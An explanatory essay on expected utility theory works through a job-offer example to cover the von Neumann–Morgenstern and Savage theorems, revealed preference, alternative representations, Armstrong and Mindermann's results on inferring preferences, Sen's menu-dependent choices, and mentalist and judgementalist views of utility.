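# Whether decision-making is best modelled as evaluating outcomes through a utility function

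## What a utility function is and what is claimed for it

Expected utility theory is a theory of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent assigns a number to each possible outcome, and this assignment is her utility function. For each action available to her, she multiplies the number for each outcome by its probability and adds the products. She then chooses the action with the largest sum. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Economists use the theory to explain what people buy and insure, philosophers use it to describe what a rational person would do, and some writers on artificial intelligence use it to predict how advanced systems would act. Critics doubt that people or machines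 decide by scoring outcomes, and some doubt that rationality requires it.

### The job example

An engineer has a secure job and an offer from a start-up. If she joins, she cannot have her old job back, and the start-up succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails.

She has two *options*, or things she can choose to do: stay or join. There are three *outcomes*: she keeps the job, she joins and the start-up succeeds, or she joins and it fails. An outcome has to describe everything about the result that matters to the decision. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma borrows a test for this from the philosopher James Joyce: if some further circumstance would make the agent like an outcome more or less, the description is still too coarse. If the engineer would mind failure less with savings in the bank, then "the start-up fails" covers at least two outcomes. Further circumstances like this matter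 in nearly all real decisions, but in this simplified example the engineer cares only about the three results listed.

A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Joining is a lottery with success at probability 0.5 and failure at 0.5, and staying is a lottery with the job at probability 1. A *preference* is an attitude that ranks two lotteries. Theorists disagree about whether it is a judgement that one lottery is more worth choosing or only a disposition to choose it.

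If u(O) is the utility of outcome O, the *expected utility* of a lottery L that yields outcomes O₁ to Oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ).

If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, joining has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The engineer ranks success above the job and the job above failure, so the job has a utility between 0 and 1. Under the theory, she should join if that utility is 0.4 and stay if it is 0.6, so her ranking of the three outcomes doesn't determine her choice.

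### Where the number comes from

The earliest version of the theory avoided the difficulty by using money. Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces it to Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat in 1654, in which Pascal valued a gambler's stake at its average payout. That rule is a poor guide for someone down to her last dollar, and it assigns infinite value to certain coin-tossing games that most people would pay very little to play. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer each proposed averaging the "utility" of money instead, which grows more slowly the more money one has. Bernoulli suggested using the logarithm of total wealth. This helps with gambling, but it doesn't provide a way to measure what a secure job is worth to a particular engineer.

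By the early twentieth century some economists, including Vilfredo Pareto, had concluded that utility numbers could have no meaning beyond the order in which they rank options. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out their challenge. Choices show that a person ranks tea above coffee, but they seem to show nothing that would make her utility for tea 3 rather than 100. If utilities represent only order, then 0.4 and 0.6 can serve equally well as the utility of a middle-ranked option, and "maximise expected utility" is an instruction without content.

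Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926 by considering how a person ranks lotteries as well as outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. The resulting procedure, called the standard gamble, works as follows for the engineer.

1. Choose two outcomes that she does not rank equally and give them any two numbers in the right order. Here success gets 1 and failure gets 0.
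2. Offer her the job for certain against a lottery that yields success with probability p and failure otherwise. At p = 0.95 she takes the lottery, and at p = 0.2 she keeps the job.
3. Adjust p until she is indifferent. Suppose that this happens at p = 0.6.
4. The lottery at that point has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. She ranks the job equal to it, so u(job) = 0.6.

Joining offers only 0.5, so she stays.

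The same procedure assigns utilities to outcomes outside the original range. Suppose she might also end up running a successful start-up, and she is indifferent between ordinary success for certain and an even chance of running the start-up or failing. Then 1 = 0.5 × u(running it) + 0.5 × 0, so running it has utility 2. For a failure that also leaves her in debt, we find a lottery between debt and ordinary success that she ranks equal to plain failure. If the lottery gives success a probability of 0.2, then 0 = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × u(debt), so debt has utility −0.25.

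These numbers measure utility, not money or pleasure. According to *Utility*, another chapter of the same textbook, utility in this sense covers whatever motivates the agent, including moral commitments, bodily cravings and the kind of person she wants to be. If the engineer is reluctant to leave because her colleagues depend on her, the 0.6 already reflects that reluctance.

The fourth step may seem circular, since it assumes that she ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the claim in dispute. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that the method uses this principle to infer utilities from choices, much as we infer temperature from the height of the mercury in a thermometer by assuming a relation between them. The assumption can turn out to be false. For example, an engineer might rank success above the job but refuse any lottery with a chance of failure, however small. No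 value of p would then make her indifferent, so the procedure could not assign a number to the job.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly when the procedure succeeds. In what follows, A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B means that she is indifferent between them, and A ≿ B means that one or the other holds. The lottery pA + (1−p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. Four axioms must hold for all lotteries A, B and C.

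- **Completeness:** A ≿ B or B ≿ A. Of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Her ranking does not go round in circles.
- **Independence:** if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every p above 0 and below 1. Mixing the same third thing into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.
- **Continuity:** if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, both above 0 and below 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. A good enough chance of the best beats the middle, and a poor enough chance does not.

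Suppose that both careers require the engineer to move abroad, and that either way there is a 0.1 probability that the authorities refuse her a visa and she ends up teaching at home. If she would prefer the job to the start-up were a visa certain, the independence axiom implies that she also prefers it given the risk of refusal.

The engineer with a horror of failure violates the continuity axiom. Many people have some sympathy for her when the bad outcome is death, and would say that no chance of dying is small enough to accept for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would risk crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

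The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that, for all lotteries A and B, A ≿ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). It also assumes that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. Some authors list this assumption as a fifth axiom.

Another offer shows how the axioms lead to the expected utility formula. A recruiter proposes a scheme that gives the engineer a 0.5 chance of keeping her job and a 0.5 chance of ending up in a failed start-up. Completeness and continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantee that some lottery between start-up success and failure is exactly as good to her as the job. For her, it is the lottery with a 0.6 chance of success. Independence means that replacing the job with this lottery doesn't change how she ranks the scheme.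 The scheme then gives her a 0.5 chance of a 0.6 chance of success, which is a 0.3 chance of success and a 0.7 chance of failure. The expected utility formula gives the same figure directly: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. Any lottery over these outcomes can be reduced in this way to a single chance of success, and she prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

The numbers are unique only up to the choice of zero and unit. If u represents her preferences, so does u′ = a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other utility function does so in the theorem's sense. If failure is 100 and success is 200, the job is 160 and joining is 150, so she still stays. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, and saying that success is twice as good as the job makes as little sense as saying that 20 degrees is twice as hot as 10. Ratios between differences stay the same. On either scale, the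 step from job to success is two thirds of the step from failure to job. Rescalings that keep only the order can change the choice. Squaring the original numbers lowers the job to 0.36 but leaves success at 1 and failure at 0, so joining, at 0.5, is now better than the job.

The numbers also can't be compared between people. A colleague might be indifferent at 0.6 too, and the two might rank every lottery the same way, even if one would be delighted by the top outcome and the other sees it only as the least bad option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example.

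Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, but nobody hands the engineer a certified 0.5. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 derives the probabilities from preferences as well. The objects of preference are now *acts*, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world, such as "the start-up's product works". Suppose that she would as soon win a holiday if the product works as win the same holiday if a fair coin lands heads, and that the holiday is worth the same to her either way. Then she treats the two events as equally likely. Savage shows that if her preferences over a very rich set of acts satisfy his axioms, one of which plays the part of independence, they fix a single probability function and a utility function unique up to zero and unit. The price is that she must rank some strange acts, including ones that produce the same outcome whatever happens in the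 world. (Richard Jeffrey's later theory does without them.)

### Three claims

People who say that an agent "has a utility function" may mean any of three things:

- The function *summarises* the agent's choices: someone who knew it, along with the probabilities, could work out what she would choose.
- The agent *computes* with it: something in her scores outcomes and weights the scores by probability, and her choice comes from the result.
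- It sets a *standard*: a rational agent ought to choose as if she had one.

Each of these could be true while the other two are false. Suppose a friend has written out a ranking of every offer the engineer is likely to meet. She always takes the higher-ranked offer, and the ranking happens to satisfy the axioms. A function that assigns 0.6 to the job then summarises her choices perfectly, though she never thinks in numbers. It would still do so if rationality did not require choices to satisfy the axioms, in which case a colleague who could not rank the two careers would be making no mistake.

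She might instead have the numbers but be bad at arithmetic. She keeps 1, 0.6 and 0 in mind and works out a total for every offer, but she makes mistakes on offers with five or six possible outcomes. As a result, she chooses one offer over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. No utility function summarises these choices, although she computes with one every time. If rationality does not require the axioms, the standard is false here as well.

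Or suppose that the axioms do bind every rational agent, but the engineer decides by mood. On Monday she would give up the job for a 0.5 chance of success, and on Tuesday she refuses a 0.7 chance. The standard still applies to her, and she fails to meet it. No utility function summarises her choices, and she has computed no utilities. It must be possible to fall short of a standard, since, as Buchak remarks, a norm that nobody appeared to violate would not be interesting.

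Defenders of expected utility as a standard often deny that agents need to compute it. The encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* presents expected utility as a way of assessing what a decision procedure produces, not as a procedure for the agent to follow. Thoma adds that the theory could be right about which choices are rational and still be poor advice, if most people estimate expected utilities badly and do better with a rule of thumb.

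By itself, the theorem supports only the summary, and only for agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms. It shows that such an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, but other representations are also possible. An engineer who ranked options by 2 raised to the power of their expected utility would make the same choices, though the quantity she maximised would not be an average. The standard needs two more premises, both of which philosophers contest. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes them explicit: that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, and that the function the theorem delivers is the agent's true utility function.

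What the standard requires of someone also depends on what utilities are. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, distinguishes two readings. On the mentalistic reading, which he finds typical of philosophers, utilities are psychologically real. On the behaviouristic reading, which he finds typical of economists, they merely represent preferences. Suppose the engineer really is indifferent between the job and a 0.6 chance of success, but then prefers to join when the chance is only 0.5. On the mentalistic reading, she may well have desires of strength 1, 0.6 and 0, and her mistake is failing to act on them. On the behaviouristic reading, her preferences no longer fit any utility function, so there is no expected utility that she failed to maximise, and her mistake is having that combination of preferences. Buchak describes an intermediate position, functionalism, on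 which utility is real but exists at least partly because of its role in preference. Her example of how people interpret one another suggests how someone might still have a utility function after a lapse. A person who generally gets up at seven to run, but occasionally sleeps through the alarm, still counts as preferring to exercise in the morning.

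## Utility as a summary of an agent's choices

At its most modest, the claim that the engineer has a utility function means only that her choices fit a pattern, whatever goes on in her head. Many economists have understood utility in roughly this way since Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on consumer demand.

### Revealed preference and the "as if" defence

Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that relied on purchases alone, without appealing to satisfaction or any other inner quantity. Suppose the engineer buys coffee and tea every week. In the first week both cost $1 a cup, and she buys four coffees and two teas, though the same $6 would have bought two coffees and four teas. In the second week tea goes up to $2, and she buys two coffees and four teas for $10, though her first basket would have cost only $8. If her tastes have stayed the same and she prefers more to less, no utility function fits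 both purchases.

Under Samuelson's condition, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who buys A when she could have afforded B never buys B when she could afford A. Later economists extended the condition to rule out longer cycles of choices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that any finite record of purchases without such cycles fits some utility function. An economist can therefore check whether a shopper has a utility function, in this sense, from a record of her purchases.

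Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage took a similar attitude to choices under risk. In 1948 they proposed a utility curve that flattens, steepens and then flattens again as income rises, to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Hardly anyone who insures a house has calculated with such a curve. Friedman and Savage compared people who make these choices to an expert billiard player. We can predict his shots well by supposing that he solves the equations for the paths of the balls, even if he never learned any mathematics. They argued that economists should likewise judge the expected utility hypothesis by whether people choose *as if* they had calculated and compared expected utilities.

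The view's great advantage is that it assumes little about how agents make decisions. An economist can fit a utility function to the choices of a household or firm without knowing how it makes them, and discoveries about the mechanism do not affect the function as long as the choices stay the same. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, mention applications to neurons and asocial animals, though they reject the theory as an account of human belief and desire.

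A summary can be true of a whole system but of none of its parts. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning (training a system by numerical rewards). One part, the actor, picks actions that the other part, the critic, scores highly. The critic adjusts its scores to predict the reward accurately. Neither part maximises the reward, but together they behave like a single agent that does.

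A summary of an agent's choices must cover what she *would* choose as well as what she has chosen, because the standard gamble involves lotteries that nobody will ever offer her. In *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, Elliott (2017) doubts that even this broader summary is enough. He regards preferences as mental states that cause choices, and he treats an agent's dispositions to choose as evidence for those states.

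### Other functions that fit the same choices

Elliott stresses that the uniqueness in Savage's theorem is only relative to what the theorist assumed at the start. These assumptions include the rule for combining beliefs and utilities and the form of the functions, for example that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

Zynda (2022), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, a paper first printed in 2000, showed what happens without these assumptions. His alternative agent has degrees of belief from 1 to 10. Where the usual representation gives an event the probability p, Zynda's gives it the number b = 9p + 1. The engineer then believes to degree 5.5 that the start-up will succeed and to degree 5.5 that it will fail. These add up to 11, although her belief in a certainty is only 10, so they don't behave like probabilities. She also follows a different rule.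 For each outcome she multiplies her degree of belief by the utility and then subtracts the utility, and she adds up the results:

- Joining: (5.5 × 1 − 1) + (5.5 × 0 − 0) = 4.5.
- Staying: 10 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 5.4.

She still stays. Every option's total is nine times its expected utility, so this rule always leads to the same choice as maximising expected utility.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* extends the example to several other rules. In one, the engineer's degree of belief is 10 to the power p. She raises each degree of belief to the power of the outcome's utility and multiplies the results. In another, she thinks success is more likely than not, but she is wary of risk and gives success only the weight of an even chance.

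The utilities can change as well as the beliefs. Suppose that she gives the start-up's product only a 0.25 chance of working, and that everything that happens to her matters twice as much as in the original description if it works and two thirds as much if it doesn't. Success is now worth 2. Her old job is worth 1.2 if the product works and 0.4 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.6. The table shows that all five engineers stay.

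| Representation | Belief in success | Value of staying | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Zynda's rule | 5.5 (scale of 1 to 10) | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Multiplying instead of adding | 3.16 (scale of 1 to 10) | 3.98 | 3.16 |
| Wariness of risk | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Utilities that vary with the state | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Anyone who takes preferences to be basic, and probabilities to be a way of describing them, will see no real difference between the rows. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues instead that only Zynda's rule and the multiplying rule merely restate expected utility in another notation, just as we could record lengths on a scale where laying two rods end to end means multiplying their numbers. On this view, the wary engineer and the engineer whose utilities vary with the state would really differ from the original one, even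 though we couldn't tell them apart by their choices, since all three choose alike.

Meacham and Weisberg use the point against the philosopher David Christensen. He accepts that someone's degrees of belief may differ from those the theorem assigns her, but he thinks this would be irrational. In his view, someone who is more confident of rain than of snow ought to prefer a prize she wins if it rains to the same prize if it snows. He argued that only a probability function meets this demand when her preferences satisfy the axioms, so rational degrees of belief must be probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg reply that although only one probability function fits, many functions that are not probability functions fit too, including 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0 and a probability of 0.9 into 8. Against philosophers who read beliefs and desires directly off preferences, they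 imagine that Sherlock Holmes wakes from a blow to the head with Moriarty's beliefs and desires but with his preferences unchanged. The theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities, which no longer describe his mind.

Every row of the table predicts the same choices, so someone who only wants to predict choices can use any of them. But that person cannot cite the engineer's choices as proof that she thinks the start-up has an even chance. Meacham and Weisberg add that retreating to "as if" claims makes the theorem redundant. If "she ought to act as if she maximised expected utility" means only that her preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, the theorem adds nothing to the axioms. A defender can accept this and still find the function convenient, because three numbers determine how an agent ranks every lottery over three outcomes.

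Expected utility theory may find it harder to pass Friedman and Savage's own test, which is whether it predicts choices accurately. Meacham and Weisberg argue that other theories predict human choices better at the same level of abstraction. Their examples include cumulative prospect theory and rank-dependent utility theory, both of which allow people to weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities. They acknowledge that some still defend expected utility as a description of human behaviour. This dispute is the one that matters on the "as if" view, because that view judges the hypothesis only by its predictions.

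### A function for every policy

A summary can also fit too easily. Take any agent and write down its policy, the rule that gives its action in every situation. Call a complete sequence of situations and actions a *history*. Now define a utility function over histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy prescribes, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

Any policy maximises expected utility under a function that gives 1 to every history in which the agent follows that policy and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, and no other policy can do better. A rock, for example, maximises a function that gives 1 to every history in which it does nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, build the same function step by step, with a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the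 action its policy prescribes and 0 otherwise.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction in a 2018 essay. Some writers had argued that a sufficiently advanced AI system would maximise expected utility, since otherwise others could exploit it, and had inferred that it would pursue goals in the world. Shah replied that this doesn't follow, because a robot that only twitches also maximises the expected value of some function over histories without pursuing any goal. He left open whether advanced systems will have goals, but argued that the inference needs a further premise about what kind of utility function they will have.

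The same trick works in everyday explanations of human behaviour. Meacham and Weisberg describe shoppers who will drive across town to save $10 on groceries, paying $40 instead of $50, but not to save $10 on a computer, paying $2,285 instead of $2,295. A theorist can always describe these shoppers as maximising utility by adding that they get a special pleasure from a large percentage discount. If theorists may add such pleasures whenever they need them, utility becomes whatever is left of preference after accounting for beliefs, and nobody could fail to maximise it.

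One remedy is to restrict what the function may depend on. Choices can fail Samuelson's test because it describes a basket only by the coffee and tea in it. If the description included the week of purchase, each week's basket would be unique and no two purchases could conflict. Likewise, a chess program that played random moves would soon refute the claim that it maximises a function that depends only on the game's result and ranks a win highest.

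This restriction doesn't exclude a function that gives every result the same number. Any behaviour maximises a constant function, and Jørgensen and colleagues observe that such a description makes no false predictions and no informative ones. They call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy would change if the rest of the system worked differently in some way. The engineer qualifies, since she would join if start-ups succeeded nine times in ten. A rock doesn't qualify, and neither does a simple thermostat, which would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The definition excludes only things that never adapt. A constant function still fits anything that does adapt, so the restriction on utilities is still needed.

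Another remedy is to require the function to be simpler than the behaviour. The rules of chess and the instruction to win fit on a few pages, while a list of the program's moves in every possible position would be too long to write down. Someone who knows that the program plays to win and plays well can predict the results of future games. The function for the rock contains the rock's whole policy, so it is no shorter than the policy and allows no further predictions.

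Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, a goal together with a way of pursuing it can't be much simpler than the resulting behaviour, because "pursue this goal in this way" is itself a program for the behaviour. This is also why the chess program's policy counts as simple. It is more useful to compare the goal and method with a plain list of actions, and the comparison works best if the theorist says in advance how the agent is supposed to pursue its goal. The claim that a system has a utility function can turn out false only if the theorist fixes the function's domain and the method of pursuit beforehand.

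### Choices that may be mistakes

It is harder to specify in advance how people pursue their goals, because they pursue them badly. Suppose the engineer always underestimates how long the walk to the station takes and misses her train most mornings. A theorist who takes her choices at face value will conclude that she prefers to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann criticise revealed preference for this reason. They say it is often an acceptable approximation, but that people who fail to reach a goal within their power didn't necessarily want to fail.

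They ask how far an observer could separate what a person wants from how well she pursues it. The observer knows her entire policy and her environment, and so can already predict everything she does. The observer's task is to split the policy into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her skill, laziness and bias. A pair fits if applying the planner to R yields her policy.

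Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy. Even complete knowledge of an agent's policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Their most instructive pair is a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R, which is R with every sign reversed. (A perfect minimiser of R itself would usually behave quite differently.) The engineer's reversed utilities for success, the job and failure are −1, −0.6 and 0, so joining has an expected utility of −0.5 and staying has −0.6. A maximiser with the original numbers stays because 0.6 is the higher expected utility, and a minimiser with the reversed numbers also stays because −0.6 is the lower one. The minimiser likes failure best and success least, but always picks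 the worst option by her own standards. An observer could not tell the two apart by making further offers.

This ambiguity is harder to remove than the ones researchers already knew from inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer rewards from behaviour. If an agent is known to choose optimally, watching it in enough different environments can leave only the zero and unit of its reward function uncertain. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such observation need not help if the agent's competence is unknown. They cite an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy an AI system adopts to assist such a person, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

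A preference for simpler hypotheses gives an observer little reason to reject the minimiser, because turning a maximiser of R into a minimiser of −R takes only two changes of sign. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that some absurd pairs of planner and reward are close to the simplest that fit, such as a planner that always outputs the person's policy, paired with a reward of zero for everything. They argue that the pair most of us would accept is probably more complex, because it has to record each bias precisely. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An adequate planner would have to capture the size of that effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about absurd and reversed pairs, given a reasonable programming language in which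 to measure program length, but their claim about the acceptable pair is a conjecture supported by informal argument.

Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose better actions but make random errors. The engineer makes the same error about the walk every morning, so an observer who assumed her errors were random would infer the wrong preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They think people already share such assumptions, because we often agree when someone is being irrational.

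An economist who only wants to forecast what the engineer will do each morning can summarise her choices as those of either a maximiser or a minimiser, because both would choose the same way. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her, because an adviser who mistook her for a minimiser would steer her towards failure.

### Choices that depend on the menu

Amartya Sen's examples pose another problem for the summary, because the choices in them are sensible and yet no ranking of the options appears to fit. A dinner guest would like the last apple in a fruit basket, but he politely takes nothing. Had there been a second apple, he would have taken this one. No utility function over "nothing", "this apple" and "that apple" fits both choices, because it would have to rank this apple both below and above nothing. The choices violate a standard condition on rankings, that an option chosen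 from a larger menu is still a best choice when other options are removed.

In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but she goes home if he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns something about her host from the extra option, so having tea with him now seems riskier. Expected utility theory can handle this case by letting her probabilities depend on the menu. It can't handle the apple example in the same way, because the guest there learns nothing new about apples.

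A utility function can fit both of the guest's choices if taking the last apple and taking one apple of two count as different outcomes. Similarly, a refusal to lie can be described as the pursuit of an outcome in which one has not lied. But if every description may mention the whole menu, no option ever appears on two menus, so no choices can conflict, and the summary is as uninformative as it was for the rock.

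A theorist therefore has to allow some descriptions of the options and exclude others. "The last apple" seems acceptable and "an apple offered on a Tuesday" does not, because the guest minds leaving someone else without fruit and doesn't care what day it is. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without knowing something besides the choices themselves, such as the chooser's aims, values or manners. For example, the guest's two choices don't show whether he is being polite or changes his mind when he sees more fruit.

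## Utility as an evaluation the agent makes

The dinner guest could clear up the doubt by telling us why he left the last apple. People explain one another's behaviour by citing desires and beliefs, and he would probably mention a wish not to seem greedy. Many philosophers and some economists hold that utilities and probabilities are more exact versions of these everyday desires and beliefs, and that they explain choices because they help to cause them.

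### Belief and desire as causes of choice

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. He goes because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office doesn't. An economist who assigns Franz a utility function over outcomes and a probability function over states of the world explains his trip in the same way, but more precisely. Dietrich and List quote the philosopher David Lewis, who called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons".

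Lewis also described how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him. The interpreter looks for the attitudes that together best meet several conditions. They should make his behaviour reasonable, and they should be ones that someone with his history ought to have. The second condition can exclude hypotheses that fit every choice. For example, it counts against the reversed engineer, who likes failure best and always picks the worst option by her own standards, because nothing in an ordinary life would lead someone to want failure most.

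Behaviourists in economics treat talk of preferences as only a useful way to redescribe behaviour. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong version of this view in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". They held that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List, who call their own view mentalism, reply that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Archaeologists, for example, have only objects such as broken pots as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived.

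Their positive argument has three premises:

1. Our best theories of economic decisions all include something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs.
2. In a normal science, we should treat whatever the best theories require as real, at least provisionally, unless we have separate reasons to doubt those theories. Physicists treat quarks and electrons this way.
3. Economics is a normal science.

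It follows that economists should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real. In Dietrich and List's view, economists need not find them in a brain scan, because the study of the mind does not reduce to the study of the brain.

I'd be wrong to overstate this conclusion, which says nothing yet about utility functions.

Dietrich and List themselves treat as serious contenders theories in which people settle for "good enough" or follow rules of thumb. If one of those theories turns out best, the argument supports the reality of thresholds or rules. If Meacham and Weisberg are right that rank-dependent theories predict choices better, the argument supports the reality of whatever those theories use instead of plain probabilities.

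*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* raises a different objection. Dietrich and List identify preferences by their role, which is to motivate action. If a preference is just whatever plays that role, then saying that the guest prefers to be polite only describes how he would respond to various situations, and a behaviourist can say that too. Dietrich and List point out that rival explanations of the guest's choices predict different answers if we ask him for his reasons, and perhaps different behaviour at the next party, but these are also responses to situations. A mentalist who wants a firmer distinction has to make claims about what happens between the situation and the response, such as whether the guest thinks of the other diners before he reaches for the fruit. Dietrich and List can accept such claims, because they endorse the economist Peter Wakker's aim of finding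 models that match the process behind a choice as well as the choice itself.

If utilities are real, the axioms also matter less. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, separates axioms of coherence, such as transitivity and independence, from axioms of structure, which require a complete ranking of a very rich set of prospects. Suppose the engineer has no preferences about Savage's stranger acts. She then has no unique utility function if the function only redescribes a ranking, but she may have one if it measures how strongly she prefers things, just as a room without a thermometer still has a temperature. Her preferences must still be coherent if they maximise expected utility. Wedgwood doubts that rationality requires even coherence of preferences in the ordinary sense, and argues that rational choices maximise expected goodness instead.

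### Preferences as judgements

Richard Bradley thinks that someone who is deliberating, like the engineer choosing a career, is trying to work out which option is actually more desirable, not just looking inward to find out what she wants. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), he therefore treats a preference as a judgement that one prospect is more desirable than another, all things considered. In *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*, Thoma (2019) also attributes to the book the claims that these comparisons are more basic than any numbers and that an agent's preferences are the only attitudes that directly constrain what she may rationally choose.

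Bradley makes the last claim because he thinks rationality can only require people to act consistently on the judgements they have. If the engineer overrates life at a start-up, she has made a mistake about value, but joining may still be the rational choice for her.

On this view she really does evaluate the two careers, but the number 0.6 may not be part of her evaluation. She can judge that the job is better than an even chance of success without judging how much better. Bradley agrees that people can rarely make exact numerical judgements, but thinks the numbers measure some graded attitude. Thoma sees a tension between these claims and suggests that someone with Bradley's other commitments should treat the numbers as a convenient record of the comparisons.

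Her main objection is that other attitudes constrain choice too. Before agents can compare prospects, they have to decide what to include in the description of each one. Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella and leaves out the chance of rain, although they believe it matters. They may choose irrationally even if their preferences are consistent and they act on them, because they have ignored their own view of what is relevant, which is not a preference between prospects.

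In Thoma's other example, a person buying a boat likes the look of mahogany, and this counts in favour of any mahogany boat. She may still judge the prospect "I own a mahogany boat" undesirable, because it covers every way in which she might come to own one. She may think, for instance, that she could afford only a leaky one or would have to bankrupt herself. Her reasons therefore include attitudes to properties, which differ from attitudes to prospects.

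These attitudes can conflict with her overall judgement. Suppose she strongly dislikes every relevant property of one boat and strongly likes every relevant property of another, but judges the first boat better overall. According to Bradley's principle, she ought to buy the first boat. Thoma thinks she ought to buy the second, because summing up her reasons wrongly doesn't give her a new reason.

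Thoma proposes that a preference should instead track what the agent's own reasons support, whether or not she has worked it out. On this account, the engineer can prefer to stay even if she has never compared the two careers, or has compared them badly. She also has fewer gaps in her preferences than Bradley's view implies, since a missing judgement leaves a gap only if her reasons don't settle the matter. But nobody has a general account of how attitudes to properties combine into a verdict. The boats are an easy case because every property favours the same option, whereas in most career choices different properties favour different options.

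### Deriving preferences from utilities

Bradley starts with comparisons and derives the numbers from them, whereas Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, takes an agent's probabilities and utilities as given and asks what she ought to prefer. He objects that the usual approach, the behaviouristic reading of utility, turns a norm into a definition.

An older argument also starts with the numbers, but its case for expected utility is that someone who always takes the higher expected utility will very probably do better over a long series of independent gambles. The engineer, however, makes this choice once. Even over a long series, doing better would be very probable but not certain, so she would still need a principle for weighing a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster.

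Easwaran uses three principles instead:

1. **Dominance:** if one act has a better outcome than another in every state, she ought to prefer it.
2. **Matching states:** if the states of two acts pair off so that matching sets are equally probable and the outcomes are the same, she ought to be indifferent. A prize if a fair coin lands heads is as good as the same prize if it lands tails.
3. **Trade-offs:** if one act is better than another by some amount in one set of states, worse by the same amount in an equally probable set, and otherwise equal, she ought to be indifferent.

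He adds that if she ought to prefer A to B and ought to be indifferent between B and C, she ought to prefer A to C.

Staying is worth 0.6 to the engineer whether or not the start-up's product works. Joining is worth 1 if the product works and 0 if it doesn't, so neither option dominates. Suppose there were a third act worth 0.5 either way. Joining is better than this act by 0.5 in one state and worse by 0.5 in the other, and the states are equally probable, so the two acts are equally good by the trade-off principle. Staying is better than the third act in both states, so she ought to prefer staying to joining. The third act can be purely hypothetical, because the argument concerns what she ought to prefer if she considers it.

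If the product had only a 0.25 chance of working, we would divide failure into three parts, each with a probability of 0.25. Moving 0.25 of utility from success to each part leaves a utility of 0.25 in every case, which is the expected utility of joining.

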